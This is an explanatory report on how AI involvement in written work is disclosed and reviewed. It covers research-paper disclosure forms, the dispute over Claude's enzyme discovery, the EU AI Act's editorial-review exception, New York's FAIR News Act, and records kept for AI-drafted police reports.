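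The dates explain more of the difference, but they cannot be the main reason either. He and Bu's search for disclosures ended in early 2025, when the rate was rising quickly. The engineering rate also more than tripled in a year, but it was still only 3.7% in 2025, the year of the EMNLP papers.

He and Bu's count may have missed some disclosure statements. They report statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask authors to put them in a separate section before the references. The full-text papers they studied also came disproportionately from open-access publishers, whose articles were easier to download.

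The most important difference is probably whether a conference or publisher asks authors for a statement while they prepare their submission. EMNLP required authors to fill in a checklist, and ICLR encouraged a disclosure section. In the engineering journals, disclosure was concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* notes that Elsevier asks for a separate declaration, and concludes that the share of papers with a disclosure largely reflects where authors are asked to make one. Computer scientists may also use AI more, or feel more comfortable admitting it. No study has compared similar papers with and without such a request, so the size of its effect is unknown.

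Low disclosure rates are common elsewhere. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found two disclosures in 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences, and one of them declared that the authors had not used AI. They also cite a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, 2.5% of which had a disclosure, and a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% of whom used AI for some part of their research. Many of those uses may not require disclosure, but a reader still shouldn't take a missing disclosure as evidence that the authors worked without AI.

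### Rules for each task

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend replacing the general duty to disclose with rules for specific tasks. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that researchers rate 3.5 or higher: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing new hypotheses. It would be recommended for tasks rated between 2.5 and 3.5, such as writing code or drafting parts of a paper, and optional for the rest, including editing for readability.

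In one proposed template, authors name the mandatory tasks for which they used AI, the ones for which they didn't, and the ones that don't apply to their paper. They then explain how they checked the AI's work and accept responsibility for the result. A false statement that AI played no part in the hypotheses would be harder to excuse than a vague sentence about "assistance", because it is specific.

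The boundaries between the categories are less certain than the scheme implies. The survey's 109 respondents were volunteers and disagreed considerably. Their average rating was 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, just above the cutoff for mandatory disclosure, and 3.31 for translation. If the AI did most of the work with little supervision, translation would rise to about 3.8 and disclosure would become mandatory. If the author did most of the work, hypotheses would fall to about 3.1 and disclosure would be only recommended. The survey therefore supports a rule based on both the task and the person's involvement, although authors would find it harder to follow.

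A standard template would also lead unrelated papers to contain nearly identical disclosure statements, so editors could no longer treat repeated wording as a warning sign. They would have to look at how authors say they checked the AI's work. "Two authors tested the code" is still easy to copy, but an editor can ask which two and what they tested.

Disclosure can harm some authors more than others. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors who disclose translation may reveal that they are not native English speakers, and they suggest hiding these disclosures from reviewers. But an honest statement at submission could help an author whom an AI detector later wrongly flags.

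### A form that asks the questions

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tried to improve disclosure statements by asking authors better questions. Their online form, DAISY, lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. Authors rate the AI's support for each as none, low, medium or high, and can add notes. Other fields cover the tools they used, the data they shared with those tools and how people reviewed the output. DAISY then generates a statement that the authors can edit.

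Thirty-one researchers tried DAISY on papers they had helped to write. Each first wrote a disclosure without help, then filled in the form, which generated another. Ahmetoglu and colleagues scored the statements for six details taken from publishers' policies: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors had used it, for what purpose, to what extent, and who was responsible for the content. The average score was 1.90 for the unaided statements and 4.42 for the generated ones. Researchers accepted responsibility for the content in 16% of the unaided statements and 81% of the generated ones.

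Of the 31 participants, 15 preferred the edited DAISY statement, nine their own and seven the generated text. As a group, they also felt slightly more comfortable with the DAISY versions, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in completeness is unsurprising, because the form has questions about the same details used to score it. The order of the tasks may also have helped, since everyone had already thought about their AI use before opening the form.

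One participant first declared that ChatGPT had helped with grammar edits and that the authors had written all the content. After completing the form, the same participant declared that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. An editor who received only the first statement would have thought that the AI had only corrected the grammar.

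The second statement is probably closer to the truth, but nobody compared either one with a log. People often misremember which parts of a text came from an AI, so a longer statement can also contain more mistakes. The evaluation therefore shows that the form gets authors to report more, but not how accurate their reports are. Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest comparing DAISY statements with independent records in future.

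### Can the authors defend their claims?

Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that even an accurate disclosure tells readers how authors used a model but not whether those authors have "authorial warrant", which responsible authorship also requires. This is the ability to understand, justify and defend a claim without treating the model's output as sufficient reason to believe it.

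Two researchers could both truthfully write, "We used a model to suggest citations," after using it in different ways. One might treat the suggestions as a starting list, read every source and search separately for others. The other might let the model's suggestions determine which studies count as relevant evidence. Mirończuk calls the first case routine delegation and the second cognitive delegation, because in the second the model's output shapes a judgement on which the paper depends.

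Cognitive delegation can be acceptable if the researcher evaluates the result properly, for example by testing code against reference data or considering alternatives to an interpretation. The researcher doesn't need to be able to produce the same result unaided, which makes the standard more realistic than a ban, since a scientist can understand and test a program that would have taken months to write.

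Levy, whose argument Mirończuk discusses, raises an objection to any rule that authors must be able to defend a paper. In large human collaborations, often nobody can answer for the whole paper. A statistician may be unable to defend the laboratory work, and a biologist may not understand the statistics. Levy uses this to question whether AI's inability to answer for a paper is a good reason to deny it authorship. Mirończuk replies by applying the requirement to individual claims, so that each contributor must be able to defend their own part. The statistician and the biologist can meet this requirement, but a model still cannot.

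Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without AI, about their evidence, assumptions and methods to find out whether they can defend their claims. Thesis examiners already do this, and authors have to defend their reasoning in writing when they reply to reviewers. Live questioning takes time, which is also a practical problem with oral exams for students. Mirończuk has not tested the proposal and cautions against treating one conversation as conclusive.

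For its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video in which an author explains the submitted work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee also limits authors to five submissions each and makes the submissions public with the authors' names.

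Having to explain a proof aloud gives an author a good reason to understand it first, which a written disclosure does not. But an author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, and someone watching a recording cannot ask why a step holds. One author's explanation is also little evidence of what the others understand. A video is weaker evidence than a live conversation, but it is much easier to arrange.

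STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. Watching every video once would still take about 278 hours if each lasted ten minutes. The committee describes its rules as experimental, and it would be useful to know how often a video changed a reviewer's opinion of a paper.

### Who guided the search for an enzyme?

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long series of repeated DNA units. This layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but the new system's function was still unknown. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026)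 that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe having Claude agents survey reverse transcriptases across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to them, the session transcripts show that Claude identified the new family by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These signals support their claim that the model noticed the repeats, but not that it decided unprompted to look for them.

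Yoon and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, made at least one important choice before the search began. They chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, partly because these enzymes often occur alongside partner proteins and RNAs. In the terms used for the briefing note, the scientists supplied direction and Claude may have supplied the finding.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that compares the public accounts, shows that Anthropic's own descriptions of the human role differ:

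- The announcement limited the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".
- The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

These accounts are compatible if the discovery happened entirely in the first phase. But someone who read only the announcement would not learn that scientists directed the later analysis, which is part of the evidence for what Claude found.

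Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim of discovery. He told the New York Times, in a story The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. According to Bot Mutiny, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. He was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

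Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It acknowledged that previous studies had identified the underlying reverse transcriptase. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes who was on neither team, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Both teams could therefore have reached the finding independently.

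By October, Mestre was emphasising a different explanation. In the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

This explanation is easier to check than the one about training data. The full instructions to the agents would show whether the scientists had asked for interesting enzymes in general or told Claude to look for repeats beside them. The complete session transcripts would show whether anyone intervened before the agents delivered their reports. Neither would show why the scientists chose this family of enzymes or what Claude had learned in training. Mestre's team could use its dated files and conversations with Claude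 to show when it knew about the repeats. Those records could not show that the team's information had reached Anthropic's scientists or a later model.

A conventional disclosure statement would tell a reader little about how much the scientists contributed to a hypothesis. Under Mohapatra and Pruthi's template, Anthropic would have to disclose that it had used AI to propose new hypotheses, but it could truthfully write the same sentence whether its scientists had given Claude a general instruction or a strong hint.

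## When does an editor's review replace an AI label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation holds *editorial responsibility*, which means legal responsibility for publishing it. Many scientific publishers, by contrast, require authors to disclose substantial AI use even if the authors have checked every word.

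Readers of an unlabelled article get an editor's review instead of information about who wrote it. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how thorough the review is and whether anyone else can find out that it happened.

### Which texts need a label

The duty to label falls on the organisation that uses the AI, while the companies that make AI systems have a separate duty to mark the systems' output so that software can detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A newspaper is responsible for how its reporters use AI, and for freelancers who work under its control, so an individual reporter has no separate duty. Publishers outside the EU have to follow the rule if they foresee readers there.

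A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. The analyst's briefing note would not need a label while only the minister and a few officials could see it. If the ministry put the note on its website, the note would need either a label or a proper review.

The Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly. Its examples include an AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision, a lifestyle article on diets and disease that an AI partly rewrote, and an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media page. Fantasy novels are exempt, and so is a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked. Publishers don't have to label anything they published before 2 August, but the rule applies to an article that an AI wrote in July and a newspaper published on or after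 that date.

### What counts as a review

The law accepts either human review or editorial control. The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the reliability of its sources, and uses that power in practice. Both are forms of *substantive review*, in which a person examines the content, sources and accuracy and can change or reject the work.

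Spell-checking and grammar correction are not enough. Neither is an automated review, an editorial policy that merely exists, or quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content. The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Text | Human involvement | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article altered by AI | The editor-in-chief exercises control, and the publisher is responsible | No |
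| AI-written public safety warning | An official approves it, and the agency is responsible | No |
| AI translation of a person's article | A person reviews the translation | No |
| AI-written articles on EU policy | Nobody reviews them | Yes |
| AI-written articles that another AI reviews and edits | An editor checks only the grammar | Yes |
| Self-published AI-written book on climate change | No competent person reviews it | Yes |

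The safety warning is the least clear of these. The official "approved" it, but approval without real engagement doesn't count, and the example doesn't include what the official checked. The approval on file would be the same whether the official compared the warning with the forecast or only glanced at it.

Human review requires knowledge of the subject, so a sports reporter probably could not clear an article about cancer drugs. The definition of editorial control, by contrast, mentions authority and substantive grounds but not subject knowledge, so an editor-in-chief who knows little about cancer drugs might qualify if someone has checked the facts and sources. Newspapers have long worked this way, but it makes the exception easier for an established newsroom to use than for a blogger.

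The exception depends on the review, not on whether the published article is free of errors. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that an editor who checks an article carefully but misses one error would lose the exception. A glaring false claim would be evidence, though not proof, that nobody checked the article.

### Changes after the editor signs off

The exception also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes to a text after the editor has approved it, because the result counts as AI text again. For example, if a website's software adds an AI summary to an approved article, the summary needs a label unless someone reviews it too. A spelling correction would presumably make no difference, because it doesn't change the substance.

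The order of the work matters as much as the amount of checking. An outlet can leave off the label if AI writes the draft and an editor then checks it. If a reporter writes the article, an editor checks it and AI then translates it for another edition, the outlet needs a second review to leave off the label, even though a person wrote the original.

Newsrooms often use AI near the end of the process. In a 2023 survey cited in the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), roughly 70% of journalists said their organisations used generative AI for jobs such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating. An editor who wants to rely on the exception has to know which of these tools run after approval.

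### A general account of review, but no record for each article

The EU's voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content also gives publishers a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it. Publishers who don't sign have to show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

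Commitment 4 of the code, as Bontcheva and colleagues drafted it, covers the exception for reviewed text. Signatories must have a policy for reviewing text before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and describe in general terms the procedures and staff that make review possible. The code explicitly makes it optional to document the review of individual texts.

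If a newspaper or broadcaster already follows editorial standards and is subject to media regulation or self-regulation, it can rely on its existing procedures instead of writing a new policy.

There are good reasons to keep these demands light. If a newspaper publishes 200 articles a day and each review record takes five minutes, the records add up to almost 17 hours of work a day, or the full working time of two editors. The editors would probably fill in the forms without much thought, which would make the records nearly worthless.

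Press freedom is a stronger reason. A government that could demand the review file for any article would learn which editor doubted which claim, and what the newspaper decided to leave out. Officials could use such requests to harass a newspaper that criticised them. A detailed file might also expose a confidential source by showing that an editor had confirmed a claim with a particular civil servant. Under the code, the commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

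But without such records, it is difficult to check whether a particular article follows the law. A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a reporter wrote the whole article, an AI wrote it and an editor checked it, or an AI wrote it and nobody checked it, which is the only one of the three that breaks the law.

A regulator has more powers but may not find out much more. Suppose someone complains about an unlabelled article on hospital waiting times, and a watermark detector indicates that an AI wrote most of it. The publisher replies that an editor reviewed the article. It can produce its policy, the name of the responsible editor and a description of its staff, and none of these would show that anyone had checked the waiting times. The Commission considers an editorial policy insufficient without real review, but the code does not require signatories to have evidence that a review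 took place. The regulator could still question the editor, much as universities question students about their work, but the editor may have handled a thousand other articles since and may not remember this one.

A much smaller record, such as the editor's name, the time of approval and a hash of the approved text, would avoid most of the objections. A publishing system could create it automatically, and it would contain nothing about sources. It would show who claimed to have checked the facts and whether the published text was still the approved version, though it would not prove that the editor had done the checking. Without some record of the approved version, nobody can enforce the rule about later AI changes.

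Publishers must make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find, so readers can at least find out whom to ask. Publishers may put these details in a website's terms and conditions, but the Commission does not allow them to put the AI label there, reasoning that users often don't read the terms.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The maximum fine is the same as for AI companies that fail to mark their output: €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A publishing group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small news site with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The authorities have to consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate, so a fine for a single missing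 label is unlikely to come close to these amounts.

### What newsrooms promise

Established media can rely on their own procedures, so the contents of those procedures matter more than they used to. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) lists Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The Guardian among the major outlets that had published AI guidelines by the summer of 2023.

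Those first guidelines differed in what they promised readers. CBC promised to tell its audience about any AI-generated content before they read, watched or heard it. The Guardian promised to be open with readers when work included significant AI-generated elements. Reuters promised "robust disclosures" about its use of AI tools, which left more room for judgement about individual stories.

The newsrooms also differed on who had to approve the work. The Guardian required a senior editor's explicit permission for significant AI elements, as well as human oversight and evidence of a specific benefit. CBC required one of its journalists to vet or vouch for everything it published. Reuters made its reporters and editors responsible for approving any content that relied on AI. The Guardian's rule makes it easiest to identify who made the decision, but giving permission to use AI is not the same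 as checking what it produced.

All three outlets promised both disclosure and human review. EU law requires only one of the two, so a newsroom that followed CBC's original rule would label many articles that the law exempts. An outlet could drop the promise of a label, keep the review and still comply.

Editors regularly update such guidelines as the uses of AI change. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, complained to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms "can change them at will, and they're not enforceable". In Europe, however, a newsroom that ignored its own review procedure would risk losing the exception, but the regulator would first have to find out.

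Union contracts are harder to change. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal organisation for journalists, told the Initiative that contract negotiations had produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms in the previous two years. A union can enforce a contract, and its members work in the newsroom, so they may know whether editors really review AI drafts.

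### Reviews that missed the errors

In one well-known case, a promised review failed at CNET, an American technology news site. In late 2022 and early 2023, CNET published 77 explanatory articles, mostly about personal finance, that an AI tool had helped to write, and told readers that its editors had edited and fact-checked them. After other journalists found mistakes, CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41. It described only a small number of the corrections as substantial. One article had stated that a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, instead of $300.

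An editor could have caught that error with a quick calculation. Either nobody checked the figure, or someone read it and found it plausible because the sentence was fluent and the number looked familiar. Readers couldn't tell which from the articles, and the published statement was the same whether or not an article needed correction. Under the EU rule, CNET could have claimed the exception and not mentioned AI, which would have given readers less reason to look for mistakes.

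Other outlets have had similar trouble more recently. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment in which The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, had AI write 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the newsroom's guardrails. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI mistakes in journalism at outlets ranging from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). A list of known errors cannot show how often review fails, because it leaves out mistakes that editors caught and mistakes that nobody has noticed.

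Extensive editing does not guarantee that anyone checked the facts. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, describes a book of his that went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later discovered that 26 quotations did not hold up and that AI had invented some of them. An inspector who saw the edit history would probably have concluded that the review was thorough. To catch the invented quotations, someone had to look up each quotation, and that work might not have left any tracked changes.

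Speed is another warning sign. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reported that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for the business news site. In an eight-hour day, 50 stories leave less than ten minutes each for choosing the subject, prompting the AI, reading the result and checking it. Unless other people check the stories, such a review seems unlikely to meet the Commission's standard. A regulator could count the stories without seeing internal files, so output per editor may be one of the few useful signs an outsider can measure.

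### New York's FAIR News Act

New York has come close to adopting a different rule. In June 2026 its legislature passed the FAIR News Act with bipartisan support in both chambers, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a conspicuous notice on any news content accessible in New York, including sport and entertainment coverage, that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The state's attorney general could seek a court order against violators, with penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

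Under the NY FAIR News Act, an editor's review would not replace the AI label. The final bill exempts only content eligible for copyright registration. The New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR News Act* describes an earlier version that also required an employee with editorial control to review AI-made content before publication, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

In the US, copyright depends on whether a person created enough of the expression, so New York's exemption rewards writing where the EU's rewards checking. The two rules can give opposite answers about the same article:

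| Article | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks every fact in an AI draft and changes nothing | No label | Label |
| A reporter rewrites half of an AI draft, and nobody checks the facts | Label | Probably no label |
| An AI summarises a reporter's article, and nobody reads the summary before it appears | Label on the summary | Probably a label on the summary |

The EU's answers in the first two cases would better serve a reader who wants to know whether to trust an article. New York's answers make more sense if the aim is to protect writers' jobs, and the bill refers to a strong government interest in "the preservation of human news work".

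The exemption might also cover far more than its sponsors intended, because copyright sometimes protects only part of a work. In the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it covers the author's text and the arrangement, but not the AI images. If a partly protected article counts as "eligible", rewriting a few paragraphs might remove the duty to label the rest. A court could instead decide that the exemption covers only the human-written parts.

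The R Street Institute, which promotes free markets, objects that editors would have to answer an unsettled question of copyright law for every article, image and broadcast segment. It expects editors to label everything as a precaution or stop using AI, and thinks small newsrooms would suffer most because they cannot afford legal advice.

The word "substantially" is also unclear because the bill doesn't define it. Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether the word covers grammar help or research. The EU's rules avoid some of this uncertainty, because a newsroom that reviews everything properly doesn't need to measure how much of the work AI did.

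Rottman's main objection is constitutional. He argues that the law would force news organisations to adopt the government's message about a controversial technology, and that the First Amendment protects editorial decisions much more strongly than advertising. He also worries that officials could use court orders to stop publication. FIRE, a free-speech group, fears that the law would discourage critical coverage of the people who enforce it. Both objections would apply even if the bill's definitions were perfect.

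A European-style exception might not satisfy these critics. To decide whether an editor's review was substantive, an American official would have to judge how well a newsroom did its work, which interferes with editing more than asking about its software does. But the FAIR News Act could also interfere with editing. It gives the attorney general subpoena power, and the best evidence of how much an AI wrote would be the newsroom's prompts and drafts. The attorney general could demand these even if the law doesn't require newsrooms to keep them.

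Supporters reply that voluntary policies have not been enough. In The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Patricia Fahy, presents it as a way to protect public trust in reporting. Several entertainment and media unions back it. Schleuss expects it to make newsrooms keep their promises. The final text can hold them only to promises to label, because the legislature removed the part about review.

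Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on the bill by 1 October, and she has until 31 December to sign or veto it. If she signed it on the last day, it would take effect on 1 March 2027.

Governor Hochul's other decisions on AI bills have been mixed. She has signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, but on 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about possible inaccuracies. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she called the bill inflexible and thought it might conflict with free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work. She could raise a similar objection to the FAIR News Act because it covers entertainment programming, although the copyright exemption would exclude much of the artistic work.

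Hochul could also ask for changes. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that, in return for amendments next year, she agreed to sign at least five of the 61 bills she had just decided. An amendment could define "substantially" or restore a role for human review, but it would not answer the argument that the state should not tell newspapers what to print.

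## What do government documents record about who wrote them?

In the EU, public bodies can use the same exception as newspapers and leave the AI label off a published text that an official has reviewed. But the public never sees most government documents, and errors in some of them can do more harm than errors in a news story. Prosecutors rely on police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges rely on them to decide whether to detain a person before trial, according to *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports. An officer may also have to defend the report in court months later.

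Police reports are now one of the most common kinds of American government document written by people and AI together. Axon, which makes Tasers and dominates the US market for police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes the first version of a report. A company spokesperson told Proof News that officers had used it for 100,000 incident reports in its first year (*Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*).

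### From body-camera audio to a police report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the software drafts a police report from camera audio. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person, as if the officer had written it.

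The model works from the transcript, not the video, so it has no direct information about anything that nobody mentioned aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while the camera is running, translate aloud when people speak another language, and repeat what people tell them. An officer who follows this advice starts composing the report at the scene, and has to add later anything that went unmentioned, such as a broken window.

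Officers can also add details just before the model writes. The software lists points that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer types or dictates answers, which the model works into the narrative. Agencies can let officers create a draft from these notes alone, without a recording. Like the analyst's three findings in the briefing note, the notes are a person's ideas that the model puts into words. Axon does not store them, and the audit trail, a log of certain actions in the software, shows only whether the officer supplied any.

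The transcript is also an imperfect source. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening. A model might turn this into agreement or even a confession. The California committee heard about a similar mistake in healthcare, where an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Only someone who was there, or who checks the recording, is likely to catch such an error.

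### The checks, and how to weaken them

Draft One has several features meant to make officers read the draft, but the police agency controls most of them.

| Check | What it does | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Marks places where the audio lacked information; the officer cannot submit the report until they are gone | The guide lists no setting for this |
| Planted errors | Inserts absurd sentences that the officer has to delete | Optional |
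| Minimum editing | Requires changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and can be only a warning |
| Signed statement | The officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report | The wording |
| Blocked incidents | Refuses to write drafts about felonies or arrests | On by default, but the agency can allow both |

The planted errors are easy to spot. One of Axon's examples describes an international spy network of trained squirrels. An officer who skims the draft will probably notice that, but might miss a wrong street name or a statement attributed to the wrong person.

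The editing requirement is also easy to meet. On a 400-word draft, a 10% threshold is 40 words, and the software counts words that the officer has moved or deleted, so moving one 40-word paragraph should be enough. Filling in a blank also counts, but deleting a planted error does not. Passing either check does not by itself show that the officer exercised judgement.

The signed statement is an attestation. By default, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, states that they reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection, and offers to testify to its accuracy. But an officer working in Axon Evidence, the company's system for storing recordings, can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software asks for a signature. Officers can also sign without having replayed the footage. By default, users in a newly created role can read transcripts and create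 drafts from them but cannot play recordings.

Some agencies have turned off the optional checks. Police in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, disabled the planted errors, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge kept them, according to Westword, a Denver news outlet. Records obtained by the journalist Tekendra Parmar show that agencies also turned off features that reveal which reports AI had drafted, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025). EFF found that a software bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

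Readers of a signed report therefore need to know the agency's settings at the time to judge how far to trust the signature. The audit trail records changes to those settings and who made them.

### The drafts that nobody kept

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police reports, emails, contracts and software settings from agencies that used Draft One. Its main finding was that the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The officer edited the text in a browser window and copied it into the police records system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. After that, the only way to establish which sentences came from the officer and which from the model was to ask the officer.

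At a roundtable about the product, a senior manager at Axon said the company did not store original drafts "by design", because it did not want "to create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version of a report either.

The comparison with a word processor is partly fair, since few people want to keep every half-finished sentence. But EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while Draft One combines text from two parties. The model's draft could count as a separate record, much as a witness statement written by one officer and corrected by another would normally exist in both versions. EFF's argument is stronger here, because if a report contains a false claim, it matters a lot whether the officer invented it or failed to notice it, and an officer facing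 discipline for dishonesty would have good reason to blame the software.

Agencies also had trouble finding out which reports involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure at the end of each report and could search for the words "Draft One". In EFF's guide to requesting these records, a sergeant in Frederick notes that his department could identify its AI reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off.

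Axon could identify AI-drafted reports more easily than its customers could. When a journalist asked Frederick for its AI-drafted reports in 2024, Axon told the department that there was no filter for them, then exported a list from its own internal records. EFF asked Axon in March 2025 whether agencies could now make such lists themselves, but Axon did not answer. Agencies now seem able to, since the May 2026 guide describes a report that shows Draft One use across a whole agency.

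### What California requires

California's legislature responded with a bill, SB 524, that became California's *Penal Code section 13663* and took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Public Defenders Association, whose members represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, sponsored it. In the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, the association's director, Kate Chatfield, argues that everyone in a case, including the accused, deserves to know who wrote the police report. The law asks for four records:

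- The report has to name each AI program used and state prominently that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". This notice can go on every page or in the body of the text.
- The officer who prepared the report has to sign it, verifying that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency has to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
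- For the same period, the agency has to keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the report was based on.

The bill originally required the notice on every page. Two police groups, the California Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California, opposed it. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that they worried about the administrative burden, although the research association's president thought the amendments had improved the bill. Fresno's police department already produced disclosures and audit trails and expected to make only a minor change.

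Keeping the first draft was a bigger change, because Draft One discarded it. When the governor signed the bill, EFF predicted that agencies would have to save the drafts themselves, persuade Axon to change the product, or stop using Draft One. Axon, which had told reporters it was committed to complying with the law, changed the product. The guide describes a feature, due in December 2025, that can store the original draft.

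The feature is off by default because Axon does not want to store drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A Californian agency that relies on Draft One to keep its drafts must therefore turn it on and choose the right deletion settings. If the agency links the drafts to the recordings, the software deletes each draft when the last recording behind it expires. A draft could then disappear years before the report, which would break the law. Axon warns agencies against this setting if they keep reports longer than recordings. Drafts can also disappear when an agency seals part of a case file and redacts the narrative, so Axon advises saving a copy first.

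The software stores only the version that the model produced, before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. A defence lawyer who has that version and the final report can see the overall difference between them, but cannot tell whether the officer spent twenty minutes on the changes or made them all in the last thirty seconds.

| Question | Where to look | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
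| Did AI help to write the report? | Notice, audit trail | Yes or no |
| Which recording did it use? | Audit trail | The recording, which the lawyer can compare with the report |
| What did the model first write? | Stored draft | The full text |
| What did the officer change? | Stored draft and final report | The net changes, without order or timing |
| What did the officer tell the model beforehand? | Audit trail | Only that the officer added something |
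| Did the officer check the facts? | Signature | That the officer says so |

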